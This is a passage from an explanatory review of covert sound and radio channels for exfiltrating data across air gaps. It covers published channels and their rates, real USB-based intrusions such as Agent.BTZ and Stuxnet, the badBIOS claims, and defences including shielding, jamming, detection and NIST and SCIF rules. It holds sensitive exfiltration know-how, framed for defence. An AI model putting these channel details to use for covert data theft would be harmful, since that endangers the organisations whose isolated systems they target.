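| *TEMPEST-LoRa* | Video cable | Ordinary LoRa receiver | 21 kbit/s at 40 m; 24-bit messages at up to 87.5 m in a slower setting | Sun and colleagues |
| *TrojPix* | Video cable | Software-defined radio, directional antenna and amplifier | 8.1 Mbit/s at 20 m with 0.8% errors; 2 Mbit/s at 10 m without errors | Zhang and colleagues |
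| GSMem | Memory bus | Phone with modified firmware | 100–1,000 bit/s at 1–5.5 m | Sun and colleagues |
| BitJabber | Memory bus | Software-defined radio | 100–300 kbit/s within 3 m | Sun and colleagues |
| *RAMBO* | Memory bus | Software-defined radio | 1,000 bit/s at 3 m with 2–4% errors; 100 bit/s at 7 m without errors | Guri |
| *USBee* | USB data wires | Software-defined radio | 160–640 bit/s, distance not reported | Guri and colleagues |
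| *SPECTER* | USB power management | Software-defined radio | Rate not reported, antenna touching the cable | Choi and colleagues |
| *COVID-bit* | Power supply | Phone or laptop with a small antenna | Up to 1,000 bit/s; range of 2 m or more | Guri |
| *ODINI* | Processor's magnetic field | Magnetic sensor | 40 bit/s at 1 m | Zhang and colleagues |
| MAGNETO | Processor's magnetic field | Phone's magnetometer | Up to 5 bit/s | Choi and colleagues |

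Radio can carry data faster than sound mainly because it has more bandwidth. Ordinary loudspeakers can play inaudible sound across a band about 2,000 Hz wide. The fastest *TrojPix* test sampled 20 million times a second, which can capture a band up to 10,000 times as wide. A channel's capacity grows in proportion to its bandwidth, so even a crude method can achieve a high data rate.

The transmitter is also faster. A loudspeaker has to move a diaphragm and a fan has to change speed, while the voltage on a video cable can flip within a few billionths of a second. Echoes matter less than they do for sound. Radio reflections usually die away in well under a millionth of a second, so the sender can start the next symbol almost immediately.

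Guri has used computer power supplies to send data both as sound and as electromagnetic signals. *POWER-SUPPLaY* reports useful rates of up to 40 bit/s within a metre using sound, while *COVID-bit* reaches up to 1,000 bit/s with electromagnetic signals. The computers and receivers differed, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

Some radio channels are slower than sound channels. The laptops that exchanged PINs in near-ultrasound reached 4,000 bit/s, faster than *AirHopper*, *RAMBO*, *USBee* and *COVID-bit*, and audible sound in an empty office reached 6,700 bit/s. Of the radio channels, only *TrojPix*, BitJabber and *TEMPEST-LoRa* clearly exceed those rates. The first two need a software-defined radio nearby and the third needs a suitable LoRa receiver, whereas a phone's built-in microphone is enough for many of the sound channels. But radio goes through walls, so the receiver does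 not have to be in the same room.

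## Have such channels been used in real attacks?

Nobody has publicly documented an attack in which an unmodified computer sent data across an air gap by sound or radio. Attackers have breached isolated networks many times, but in every case where investigators could work out the method, the attackers used USB drives that people carried between machines. Sound and radio channels may be of little use to real attackers, or investigators may have no good way to detect them.

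### How attackers crossed real air gaps

The oldest known example is USBStealer, a tool used by the espionage group Sednit. SecurityWeek dates one sample to 2005, although nobody described the tool publicly until 2014.

The worm Agent.BTZ reached classified US military networks in 2008, and two accounts of the infection both begin with a USB drive. In the best-known version, which Guri (2018) told at the Black Hat security conference, somebody left an infected drive in the car park of an American base in the Middle East, and it ended up in a laptop connected to the network of US Central Command. The worm spread from there, and the Pentagon spent nearly a year removing it. Antipov (2026), in *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек*, traces the infection to drives from a nearby stall and describes fourteen months of embarrassment. Some experts attribute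 the worm to the Turla espionage group, but others are unconvinced.

Stuxnet also entered Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz on a USB drive, as Ray Kelly of Black Duck Software recalled in CPO Magazine. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, so its code ran without anybody opening a program. Although its purpose was sabotage, it also collected information about Siemens engineering projects on the machines it infected.

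ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks. A malware framework is a set of malicious programs that work together. All 17 ran on Windows, carried out some form of espionage, and used USB drives to move data in and out. ESET found no actual or suspected use of a covert physical signal.

Most of these frameworks begin with an infected computer that has internet access. Malware on it waits for somebody to plug in a USB drive, copies itself onto the drive, and collects stolen files when the drive comes back. In a few cases no internet-connected computer was involved, and the attackers apparently had an operator or collaborator on site. According to WeLiveSecurity, about half the frameworks could only carry data out, while the others could also bring in commands.

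The 100% figure may be slightly too high, because elsewhere in its review ESET writes that "practically all" of the frameworks used USB drives to transfer data. Three of the frameworks appear only in the Vault 7 documents, a leaked collection about CIA hacking tools, so ESET had no samples of those three to examine.

The evidence can be incomplete, as it is for Ramsay, malware that ESET announced in 2020. Ramsay gathered Word, PDF and ZIP files in a hidden folder, and some versions spread by attaching themselves to programs on removable drives. But ESET could not identify the component that sent the documents out, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ramsay Malware*. Threatpost reported that the malware was still under development and had few visible victims, possibly because its targets were isolated. The missing component isn't evidence of a sound or radio channel,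 but it does mean that investigators sometimes have to infer how data left a computer from how the malware got in.

### Cases since the ESET review

GoldenJackal is an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats. ESET found one set of its tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and another at a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. Both sets could reach air-gapped computers, and ESET considers it unusual for one group to build two such sets in five years.

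At the embassy, an infected computer with internet access put malware on a USB drive, and somebody then plugged the drive into an isolated machine. The malware saved a description of that machine to the drive. When the drive was plugged back into the first computer, the malware sent the description to the attackers, who replied with more programs for the drive to carry to the isolated machine. Another tool on the connected computer collected stolen files from the drive and sent them over the internet. ESET never saw the component that copied those files onto the drive, but the collection tool is good evidence that they left by USB. ESET had no comparable evidence for Ramsay.

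The North Korean group APT37 is using the same approach. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. The group used one tool to infect USB drives and another to relay commands and stolen data in both directions. Park names no isolated network that the group breached, so the campaign is evidence of the group's intentions and tools, not of a successful theft. Another of its tools records sound and video for surveillance, not to receive data from another computer.

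In Japan, an infected drive reached isolated military systems despite rules that should have prevented it. *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) summarises an investigation by Nikkei Asia, which had obtained internal Ground Self-Defense Force documents. Staff at a regional headquarters noticed a slow computer in February 2025. Six of the eight USB drives they tested contained the same malware, and people had plugged the infected drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data.

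*陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reports the army's own findings, published in September 2026. A soldier had brought in the drive, although the rules forbid private drives. The headquarters registered it as equipment during the response to an earthquake, and staff skipped the virus check that the rules require at every use. The defence ministry maintains that the malware could only copy itself, did not spread to the connected systems and leaked no data. The ministry has not confirmed the reported link to China. The attack may not have been aimed at the army, because Nikkei Asia found that online shops were selling counterfeit drives with the same malware.

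### The badBIOS story

The best-known claim that a real attack used a sound channel dates from October 2013, when the security researcher Dragos Ruiu described malware soon called badBIOS. It supposedly infected the BIOS, the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. He claimed that it affected Windows, Mac, Linux and BSD machines and spread through USB drives, and that infected computers without a network connection kept exchanging data by ultrasound through their loudspeakers and microphones.

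Rob Graham of Errata Security went through the alleged features one by one and considered them plausible, while Paul Ducklin of Sophos said the story might be an elaborate hoax. Ruiu then published data from the affected machines, but other people found only normal content in it. SideChannel's *usb based malware raises suspicions of hostile attacks in air gapped environments* points out that Ruiu shared no evidence that would have let antivirus companies catalogue the malware. Nobody has since proved that the malware existed.

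Hanspach and Goetz published their experiment with five laptops shortly after Ruiu's announcement. It made the ultrasonic link believable, but it is not evidence that badBIOS existed. The link needed only ordinary audio hardware and software on both machines. It was harder to believe that one piece of malware could infect the firmware of so many different computers without leaving a sample that anyone else could analyse.

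### Real signals that came close

Advertisers have used near-ultrasound outside the laboratory. SilverPush supplied software for phone apps that listened for inaudible tones in television advertisements, so advertisers could link a phone to what its owner was watching. In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to 12 developers whose apps contained this software. A year later, Daniel Arp and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig reported 234 Android apps that listened for such tones. They found no tones in the television broadcasts they checked from seven countries, but they detected them in 4 of the 35 shops they visited in two European cities.

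These beacons show that ordinary phones can pick up near-ultrasonic codes in noisy public places without their owners noticing. But they don't carry data across an air gap, and they are easier to get working than a covert channel. This is because the shop or broadcaster controls the loudspeaker and can repeat a short identification number all day, and the phone's owner has installed the app.

A leaked catalogue of the US National Security Agency lists Cottonmouth, a radio transmitter hidden inside USB equipment to allow two-way communication with malware on an air-gapped computer. Guri and colleagues point out in *USBee* that such an implant requires somebody to modify the hardware. The catalogue doesn't document a particular attack, but it suggests that a well-equipped agency saw a need for radio links out of isolated computers and preferred a purpose-built transmitter to the weak emissions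 of a normal cable.

### Do the channels matter in practice?

ESET urges defenders to deal with the methods that known malware uses before what it calls theoretical ones. The main reason to doubt that attackers use sound or radio channels is that someone who has infected an isolated computer through a USB drive can usually get the data out on a USB drive too, and the drive can carry far more. ProjectSauron, a spying tool that went undetected for five years, reserved several hundred megabytes of hidden space on its drives, according to Schneier on Security's *Yet Another Government-Sponsored Malware* (2016). Sending 300 megabytes at 140 bit/s, the rate that Carrara and Adams reached with inaudible sound in offices, would take more than six months. *TrojPix* could send that much in about 21 minutes at the speed of its file test, but only with a special radio and antenna about 10 metres from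 the screen.

In a Wired article that Ben-Gurion University reposted, Guri argues that an attacker with a covert channel doesn't have to wait until somebody next connects a drive. Avoiding that wait matters for stealing a password that will soon change, but much less for stealing a collection of documents.

Sceptics also object that the attacker has to compromise two devices. That is true when the receiver is an employee's phone or a neighbouring computer, but the USB attacks usually involved two infected computers as well. If the receiver is a dedicated radio, the attacker needs a helper nearby instead of a second compromised device. Some attackers seem able to arrange this, since some of the frameworks apparently relied on a person on site. But such a person could often just carry a drive out, unless guards search people or the computers block writing to drives.

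The choice of test equipment is a more serious weakness of the research. Eran Tromer, a computer scientist then at Columbia University who worked on *Synesthesia*, told Wired that Guri's team often tests consumer hardware, which is more vulnerable than stripped-down machines built for high security. Tromer still called the work "a tour de force" and said the team had "made a resounding case for the negative" on whether an air gap can prevent deliberate exfiltration. The experiments show that disconnecting a computer is not enough to keep its data in, but their ranges and data rates may not apply to a hardened machine in a shielded room.

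Defenders of the research reply that the best-protected sites now control removable media tightly, so attackers there will need another way to get data out. Past attacks only partly support this. ProjectSauron's drives looked like approved devices to the infected computers, and the method worked even where security software blocked unknown drives. The Japanese headquarters had strict rules, but its staff did not follow them. Having controls therefore does not guarantee that attackers can't use USB drives. The argument is much stronger for sites that let drives in but never let them out, for instance because they destroy them after use. Malware could still arrive there on a drive carrying an update, but stolen data could not leave the same way.

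The other part of the reply is that a physical signal leaves few traces, so the absence of known cases proves little. How much it proves depends on how likely investigators would be to find such a case. Suppose that a share q of all attacks on air gaps used sound or radio, and that analysts were just as likely to discover these as any others. The chance of finding none among 17 frameworks would then be

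(1 − q)¹⁷

If q were 16%, this chance would be about 5%, so a share much larger than 16% would be hard to reconcile with ESET's count. But if analysts were only a tenth as likely to discover attacks that used sound or radio as other attacks, the same calculation would allow a share of up to about two thirds. Both figures are rough upper limits, not estimates of the share. The frameworks are not fully independent, and several are older than most of the published research on these channels.

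Attacks through these channels would probably be harder to discover. ESET finds new threats largely through reports from computers that run its products, and it acknowledges that isolated systems send none. A typical USB attack also passes through an internet-connected computer, where security software might detect it, while a signal to a hidden radio bypasses that computer. Even USB attacks have gone unnoticed for years, including USBStealer, which went undiscovered for nine. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Jumping Air Gaps* (2018), one reader pointed out that sceptics had dismissed many malware techniques as implausible before attackers made them work.

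A tenth is probably too pessimistic, though. Sound leaves no trace, but the malware that produces it has to be on the isolated computer, and an analyst who obtained a copy would find code for playing tones or drawing unusual patterns on the screen. Leaked documents are a second source of evidence, independent of antivirus reports. They describe frameworks that used USB drives and implants with their own transmitters, and nobody has pointed to a software-only sound or radio channel in the documents.

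The sceptics are therefore right about most isolated networks, where a USB drive is easier for the attacker and carries more data. The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that attackers do not use these channels routinely, but only weak evidence against rare operations at sites where drives never leave and a covert channel would be most useful.

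## Which defences stop or reveal the signal?

Defences either block a step in the attack or alert somebody while the computer is transmitting. Those that act early in the attack cover the most channels. For example, keeping malware off the computer stops every covert channel, while removing a loudspeaker stops only the channels that use it.

### Keeping malware out

*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists the main ways into an isolated network: removable media, tampered hardware or software from a supplier, configuration mistakes, and deceived employees. After the Agent.BTZ malware got into its networks in 2008, the US Department of Defense banned flash drives on all government computers. Few sites can keep up a total ban, because updates and files still have to come in. A single entry point is more workable, where staff hand over every incoming drive, somebody scans it on a separate computer,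 and only the necessary files go onto media the organisation owns. Write-once discs suit this job, since malware cannot add stolen documents to a finished disc.

Outgoing media need as much attention as incoming media. USBCulprit, malware discovered in 2020, searched computers for documents, encrypted them and hid them on USB drives in a folder named to resemble the Windows recycle bin. Someone browsing the drive would probably not have noticed them. Destroying media after use prevents data from leaving this way.

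Some networks receive updates through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Because the diode points inwards, stolen data has no network path out. Strictly speaking, such a network is not air-gapped, and malware can still arrive through the diode.

Scanning is weak against an attack through a supplier. In the SolarWinds case, attackers hid malicious code in an update that the company itself then sent to its customers. Organisations can reduce this risk by installing fewer products, trying updates on a test machine first and allowing only approved programs to run. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protective measures, also tells organisations to authorise and record equipment that enters or leaves a building.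 But records alone did not protect the Japanese headquarters, which registered the infected drive as its own equipment and then skipped the virus checks.

The best evidence for controlling removable media is ESET's finding that all 17 known frameworks used USB drives. The finding shows that these controls target the right route, but not what share of attacks they stop. Insiders who are allowed to copy files are a separate problem, because they don't need sound or radio to get data out. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, reportedly downloaded classified documents onto portable storage devices.

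### Removing transmitters

An audio gap has almost no drawback if nobody needs sound. Physically removing the audio hardware is safer than switching off the audio chip in the operating system, because malware with administrator rights can switch it back on. This includes removing headphones, the small speaker on the motherboard and any loudspeakers built into the monitors. Removal eliminates only the acoustic channels that use audio hardware. Guri writes in the smartwatch paper that it eliminates acoustic channels, but his own experiments with power supplies show that others remain.

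A site that needs sound can filter it instead. A low-pass filter lets low pitches through and weakens high ones, and Hanspach and Goetz suggested it as a defence against their own laptop network. How well it works depends on its cut-off frequency and its steepness. For a common design, the Butterworth filter, the loss in decibels is

loss = 10 × log₁₀(1 + (f / f_c)²ⁿ)

where f is the frequency of the sound, f_c the cut-off, and n the filter's order, which determines how steep it is. An eighth-order filter with a cut-off at 15 kHz removes hardly anything that most adults can hear. But it weakens an 18 kHz tone by only 13 dB and a 20 kHz tone by 20 dB. If the signal was 20 dB above the noise, the Shannon-Hartley limit for that band falls from 13,300 bit/s to somewhere between 2,000 and 5,200, which is still far more than most covert links use. Moving the cut-off down to 10 kHz raises the loss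 at 18 kHz to 41 dB and pushes the signal well below the noise. Speech remains clear at that setting, though music sounds dull.

A hardware filter between the audio chip and the loudspeaker works no matter what the software does. A filter in the audio driver is cheaper and can be much steeper, but malware with high privileges can bypass it. Neither kind affects sound below the cut-off, so neither would prevent Carrara's audible "overnight attack".

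Most of the other transmitters are parts the computer needs. A site can buy machines with solid-state drives, but it cannot do without a power supply, memory or some form of display. For these parts, the defender has to focus on the receiver or the space between it and the computer.

### Removing receivers

Banning phones and watches removes the receivers that an attacker can most easily get close to the computer. The devices have to stay outside even if their microphones are muted, because apps can also pick up signals through the gyroscope or the magnetometer. A locker behind a wall works well against near-ultrasound, which walls mostly reflect, but less well against radio. *AirHopper* reached phones up to 7 metres away, so the locker should not stand right next to the room.

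The rule should name the types of device it covers, including watches, AI pendants, pins and smart glasses. Many pendants, pins and glasses record sound for long periods and send it to a server for processing, so they already have the microphone and internet connection that an attacker needs. Hearing aids and medical devices need to be decided case by case.

The main drawback of a ban is the difficulty of enforcing it. Guri warns that people may try to get around it, that checking them takes staff, and that a blanket ban can interfere with ordinary work. A ban also has no effect on an attacker's radio in the building next door or an infected office computer on the same desk.

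Separating equipment deals with the second of these. Under red-black separation, organisations keep "red" systems, which handle sensitive data, apart from "black" ones, which do not. A closed door protects better against sound than distance does, because laptops have exchanged data over almost 20 metres of corridor. Distance is more effective against weak radio signals such as *RAMBO*'s, which reached no further than 7 metres even at the slowest rate.

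Organisations also need to keep strangers at a distance. In its control on equipment placement, NIST asks them to consider entry points where people without access could still get near a system, for instance with a microphone or a device that intercepts wireless traffic. Moving the isolated computers from a street-facing room to the middle of the building is often the cheapest improvement. But *TrojPix* delivered 8.1 Mbit/s at 20 metres, so a small building may not provide enough distance.

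### Weakening the signal

Builders rate soundproof walls by Sound Transmission Class (STC), which is roughly the number of decibels by which a wall reduces sound at the pitches of speech. US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), secure rooms that typically have to reach STC 45 or 50, according to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). Builders reach these ratings with several layers of wallboard, insulation in the cavities and sealant in the gaps.

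A loss of 45 dB reduces the sound's power by a factor of about 30,000. A signal 20 dB above the noise inside the room would be 25 dB below equally loud noise outside, and the theoretical limit for 2,000 Hz of bandwidth would then be about 9 bit/s. No practical link comes close to that limit, so a good wall is probably enough protection against near-ultrasound.

The rating is less reassuring for low pitches. It covers only 125 to 4,000 Hz, and a wall rated STC 45 may block less than 30 dB at the bottom of that range, where a slow fan hums. KL Security's *SCIF Container Series*, a vendor's guide to the rules, explains that the acoustic requirements are meant to keep people outside from overhearing conversations, not to defeat somebody who sets out to intercept the sound with equipment. A wall also can't stop a watch inside the room from picking up the signal.

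Screens and furniture help less than walls. Guri estimates that an object partly blocking the path weakens a near-ultrasonic signal by 10 to 15 dB, and that a dense object blocking it completely weakens the signal by 25 to 30 dB or more, unless reflections carry the sound around it. These are rough, illustrative figures, not measurements from the watch experiments.

Stopping radio signals requires metal shielding. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) describes how to shield a room. Builders cover the walls, ceiling and floor with foil or a continuous layer of sheet metal about half a millimetre thick, and the windows with a transparent conductive film. All the metal has to connect electrically, including the window film and the door. The door's metal edges press into a seal, and someone has to test the door for radio leaks at the joints, hinges and handles.

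For a signal that spreads freely, every 20 dB of shielding cuts the range to a tenth. *TrojPix* delivered one packet at 208 metres. That range would shrink to about 2 metres with 40 dB of shielding and to about 20 centimetres with 60 dB. An ordinary building gives far less protection, since a thick concrete wall hardly affected that channel.

Air, water and electricity still have to get in. Builders run air through metal tubes that are too narrow for the radio waves, known as waveguides beyond cut-off. A round tube of diameter d carries waves only above the frequency

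f_c = 1.84 × c / (π × d)

where c is the speed of light. For a tube 2.5 centimetres wide, that is about 7 GHz. Waves far below the cut-off lose around 32 dB for every diameter of length, so a tube 10 centimetres long weakens them by 128 dB while letting air pass. A metal wire through the same tube would ruin the effect by carrying the signal out. This is one reason why shielded rooms use optical fibre, which is glass and doesn't conduct.

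Fibre can also replace the copper video cable on the desk. This removes the long wire that acts as an antenna and costs much less than rebuilding the room. The graphics card, the converters at either end and the monitor's own electronics still handle electrical signals, so the emission weakens but does not disappear. A site that relies on this measure should check for remaining emission with a radio receiver.

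The power cable needs a filter because malware can vary the current the computer draws, and an attacker can measure the variation elsewhere on the wiring. A power-line filter passes the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz and blocks higher frequencies. Very slow changes in power consumption still get through because the filter has to let the computer draw more current when it works harder.

A shielded cabinet around one computer is an alternative to a shielded room and needs the same seals, filters and air tubes on a smaller scale. The screen and keyboard stay outside unless the operator also works inside the shield. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through the metal of both cabinets and rooms, so where these fields are a concern, sites also have to keep people and sensors away from the walls.

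### Jamming

A defender can also mask the signal with noise. *SoniControl* (Zeppelzauer, Ringot and Taurer, 2018) describes an Android app that listens for near-ultrasonic messages and, if the user agrees, jams them with noise at the same frequencies. The app first tries to take exclusive control of the microphone. If this succeeds, no other app can listen and the noise is unnecessary. Jamming worked in most of the tests but failed when the sender was loud enough.

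The app has an advantage over a jammer in the ceiling because the phone's loudspeaker is right next to the microphone it has to jam. A general jammer has to fill the whole room with noise because the receiver could be anywhere in it, and that takes a lot of power. If a signal is 20 dB above the noise, even ten thousand times as much noise leaves a theoretical limit of 29 bit/s for 2,000 Hz of bandwidth, which is enough to leak a 256-bit key in nine seconds. Practical links would fail at much lower noise levels, but jamming makes a leak slower and less reliable rather than impossible.

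Guri also notes that ultrasonic noise can disturb medical and industrial sensors, and that the effects of running it for years are uncertain. Younger staff may hear it too. Jamming therefore suits short meetings better than an office where people work all day.

Radio jamming is an even poorer choice for an ordinary organisation. The signals range from a few kilohertz to several gigahertz, so a jammer that covered them all would also block phones, Wi-Fi and emergency services. US federal law forbids private companies from operating one. A computer can legally create its own interference by running programs that use the memory or processor at random moments, which disturbs channels that depend on the workload. These programs slow legitimate work, and malware with administrator rights could stop them.

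### Listening for the signal

A detector has to recognise a signal without knowing its format. Simply measuring the loudness above 18 kHz doesn't work, because jangling keys, squeaking doors and other everyday sounds reach into that band. Zeppelzauer and colleagues instead had SoniControl learn what the room normally sounds like. The app removes the audible pitches, splits the rest into frequencies, and stores about ten seconds of sound as a background model. It then compares each new slice of sound with that model using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

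D = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the share of energy at frequency i in the new slice, and Q(i) is the same share in the background. If P and Q match, D is zero. A coded tone concentrates energy at frequencies that are normally quiet, which makes D large. In its standard form D has no upper limit, but the SoniControl paper uses a scale from 0 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.5.

According to netidee (2018), the Austrian fund that paid for the work, the app reports a signal only if most of the roughly 46-millisecond slices in a 1.5-second window look unusual. A long window prevents false alarms from brief noises but makes the app less sensitive to short messages. netidee (2020) lists better detection of especially short signals among the improvements still to come.

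SoniControl recognised four commercial formats, including those of SilverPush and Google. The paper calls the detection robust but reports neither the share of signals missed nor the false-alarm rate. Without the false-alarm rate, nobody can judge whether such a detector would be usable in an office. A detector that makes a decision every 1.5 seconds makes 57,600 a day. If it raises a false alarm once in a thousand decisions, staff will get about 58 a day and soon ignore them. To limit false alarms to one a week, it could raise one only about once in 400,000 decisions.

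Hellemans, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), in *FOCUS*, built separate detectors that don't depend on the user's phone. The cheapest uses an Arduino, a simple circuit board, with a sound sensor. The sensor's output changes four times in every cycle of a tone, so a 17 kHz tone produces 6,800 changes in a tenth of a second, and the device raises the alarm at 6,750. The second uses a Raspberry Pi with a USB microphone, and measures the energy every 10 Hz between 17 and 20 kHz. A phone running similar software served for comparison. A MacBook Pro played a steady tone in a room of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, and the researchers placed the Raspberry Pi and the phone above it, beside it and in front of it. They measured these maximum distances:

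| Tone and laptop volume | Arduino, above the laptop | Raspberry Pi, worst to best position | Phone, worst to best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 kHz, full | 40 cm | 140 cm to over 200 cm | Over 200 cm |
| 17 kHz, half | 30 cm | 25 to 160 cm | Over 200 cm |
| 17 kHz, quarter | 10 cm | 10 to 60 cm | Over 200 cm |
| 20 kHz, full | 60 cm | 50 cm to over 200 cm | Over 200 cm |
| 20 kHz, half | 20 cm | Under 1 to 50 cm | Over 200 cm |
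| 20 kHz, quarter | Under 1 cm | Under 1 to 20 cm | 80 cm to over 200 cm |

Hellemans and colleagues conclude that all three devices can detect the signal "under every circumstance". That is generous, because the two cheap detectors have to be within a centimetre of the loudspeaker, and the Arduino was unreliable anywhere but above it. The Arduino also fails when there is loud noise at lower pitches, though the researchers think an added filter would fix this. Covert receivers can pick up signals from much farther away, as the laptop experiments showed.

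The detector's limited frequency range is a more serious problem for isolated networks. The Raspberry Pi detector checks nothing above 20 kHz, but the Canadian experiments used 20 to 20.5 kHz and the German laptops about 21 kHz. To protect an air gap, detectors built to find advertising beacons therefore need a wider range, ideally up to about 24 kHz. The Raspberry Pi detector also looks for steady tones. Hellemans and colleagues argue that senders use nothing else in practice, but Google's link between phones spreads each symbol over 1,500 Hz.

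The researchers set the detectors' thresholds high enough to avoid false alarms in their own room, so their results don't show how often false alarms would occur elsewhere. They also checked 30 websites and found ultrasound in one video, but could not tell whether it was a beacon. A security team would often have the same difficulty identifying a signal, because motion sensors, machinery and some household electronics also emit ultrasound. Somebody would have to trace each alarm to its source.

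Machine learning might help tell these sources apart by learning the normal sounds of a particular room in more detail than SoniControl's background model does. Such a detector would be hard to transfer to another room or machine. The neural network in *Synesthesia*, for example, did much worse on a second screen of the same model. A site that buys a detector of this kind should ask for its false-alarm rate over weeks of normal work in several buildings, because accuracy on a set of recordings is a poor guide to that rate.

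An acoustic detector puts a microphone in a room where people may discuss secrets, so it should have no network connection and ideally no way to store sound. Its only output should be a wire to an alarm light.

Radio monitoring works on the same principle. The security team records the radio spectrum around the computers while it believes they are clean, then looks for changes. This can reveal a new transmitter or a strong tone at an unexpected frequency. But computers and screens emit all the time, so Guri considers false alarms a serious problem. *TrojPix* is especially hard to spot because the video cable still emits at the same frequencies, with only slight changes in strength.

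### Watching the computer

Monitoring the computer itself can reveal the malware's activity even if the signal is too faint to detect. In their 2013 laptop paper, Hanspach and Goetz proposed software that checks all audio going in and out of a computer for irregularities, and their 2014 paper describes a working version of this audio intrusion detection system. An audio stream from a program that has no reason to play sound is suspicious, whatever its frequency.

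A tool that inspects files, network traffic and USB data would not detect the attack described in *SPECTER*, because it changes only the devices' power management. But these changes are easy to notice. Choi and colleagues point out that they can trigger notifications on the computer, make a phone's charging symbol appear and disappear, or interrupt a mouse. They recommend treating these events as security data.

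An alarm set at ten changes an hour would probably be enough to detect data sent by switching a device on and off. About half of all neighbouring bits in a random 256-bit key differ, so sending one this way takes around 128 changes, or little over four minutes at the highest published rate. The alarm would catch the transmission near its beginning and cause few false alarms, because an ordinary mouse makes far fewer than 128 changes in a working day. A faulty cable might also trigger it, but the cable would need attention anyway.

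Channels that signal by varying the computer's workload are harder to find, because bursts of activity followed by pauses are normal. The defender can look for unusually regular patterns, but video playback and scientific calculations also produce them.

Guri stresses that malware with high privileges can switch off any monitoring on the computer or falsify its results. Sending the logs immediately to a second isolated machine helps, because the malware would also have to compromise that machine to erase entries already sent. Denying users administrator rights would stop *SPECTER* outright, but not the channels that use memory, the processor or the video cable.

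### What official rules require

Control PE-19 in the NIST catalogue calls for protecting a system from "information leakage due to electromagnetic signals emanations". It sets no decibel limit and prescribes no particular shield. How much protection is necessary depends on how sensitive the data are and how much risk the organisation will accept. An optional addition requires compliance with national emissions security policies, which include the former TEMPEST policies. Many organisations leave the control out. For example, the *PE-19* page of Tarleton State University in Texas marks it as discretionary under the rules that apply to the university.

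Under NIST's control SC-31, organisations identify where covert channels could arise in a system's communications and estimate the maximum rate of each. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31* page, the control is in none of NIST's three standard sets, which cover systems with low, moderate and high security needs. Military and intelligence systems follow a separate selection of controls, so they may still address covert channels. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists three optional additions: testing whether the channels are usable, reducing their maximum rate and measuring their actual rate.

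Neither of these controls explicitly covers sound. PE-19 mentions only electromagnetic signals. SC-31 covers "storage" channels, such as a file that one program writes and another reads, and "timing" channels, such as variations in a computer's speed. An organisation could meet both requirements as written without considering its loudspeakers.

The rules for US secure rooms are more concrete. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) has chapters on walls, doors, acoustic protection and portable electronic devices, and a TEMPEST checklist. The chapter on portable devices covers approved uses, prohibitions and levels of risk, so it does not ban all devices.

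An accrediting official decides whether a room may hold intelligence material. The official and the site's security manager assess threats and weaknesses, and the official may accept an alternative to a standard measure or demand extra ones. Planners should involve the official before designing the room or ordering materials. The specification also warns that manufacturers' claims to sell ready-made compliant rooms may be inaccurate.

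A room that complies with these rules may not have a radio shield. According to In Compliance Magazine, a specialist called the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority advises on whether a particular room needs one. The magazine adds that the construction methods recommended for secure rooms will not achieve the shielding performance of NSA 94-106, a stricter National Security Agency standard that project documents often cite. A buyer who needs that performance has to specify it and have it measured.

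Public TEMPEST guidance is more detailed on installation methods than on limits, many of which are classified. It covers power filters, grounding, telephone and alarm wiring, and metal pipes that could accidentally carry a signal out. The main rules for the rooms themselves are also public. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), the US Director of National Intelligence ordered in January 2025 that all SCIFs in the country, and similar rooms for special access programmes, meet the current security requirements by the end of 2028.

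### Choosing measures for a small office

Suppose an engineering firm keeps four isolated desktops in one room. They hold design files and the key the firm uses to sign its software. The firm occupies one floor of a shared building and has a modest budget and no security staff.

A rough calculation helps to set priorities. Assume a 10% chance that malware reaches the computers over the next few years. If it does, assume a 50% chance that data leave on a USB drive and a further 2% chance that they leave by sound or radio. These numbers are invented, but the ratio between the two routes fits the record of known attacks. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.52, or 5.2%. A perfect shield against sound and radio would lower it to 5%. Halving the chance of infection would lower it to 2.6%. The firm should therefore proceed in this order:

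1. **Control what goes in and out.** One person checks all incoming files on a separate computer and copies them onto write-once discs. The firm blocks the other USB ports for storage devices and allows only approved programs to run. This takes some time every week, but it acts against every route, including the USB drives that attackers actually use.
2. **Protect the signing key separately.** The firm moves it into a hardware token that signs files without ever releasing the key. Malware could still misuse the token while somebody has it plugged in, but it could not send the key anywhere. This matters because a short key is exactly what a slow channel can carry.
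3. **Remove the audio hardware.** The loudspeakers, headphones and motherboard speakers go, which takes an afternoon and ends the fastest and longest-range sound channels.
4. **Clear the room of receivers.** Phones, watches and other wearables stay in a locker at the other end of the floor, and the office computers with internet access move to another room. This protects against near-ultrasound, noisy power supplies and most radio channels that rely on a phone.
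5. **Log unusual events.** The desktops send their records of new programs, audio use and USB changes to a fifth isolated machine, and somebody reads the alarms.

After these steps, the main remaining danger is an attacker with a good radio on the other side of a wall, which the firm cannot rule out because it shares its building. Moving the desktops away from the outer walls and the neighbours' rooms costs nothing, and fibre video links are a reasonable next purchase. A shielded room makes sense only if the firm has reason to expect an attacker who would both infect its computers and rent the office next door. The firm does not need a jammer. An ultrasonic detector would add little once the loudspeakers and phones are gone, and the money would be better spent on a second test computer for checking updates.

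## Could a key, a document or a whole AI model leak this way?

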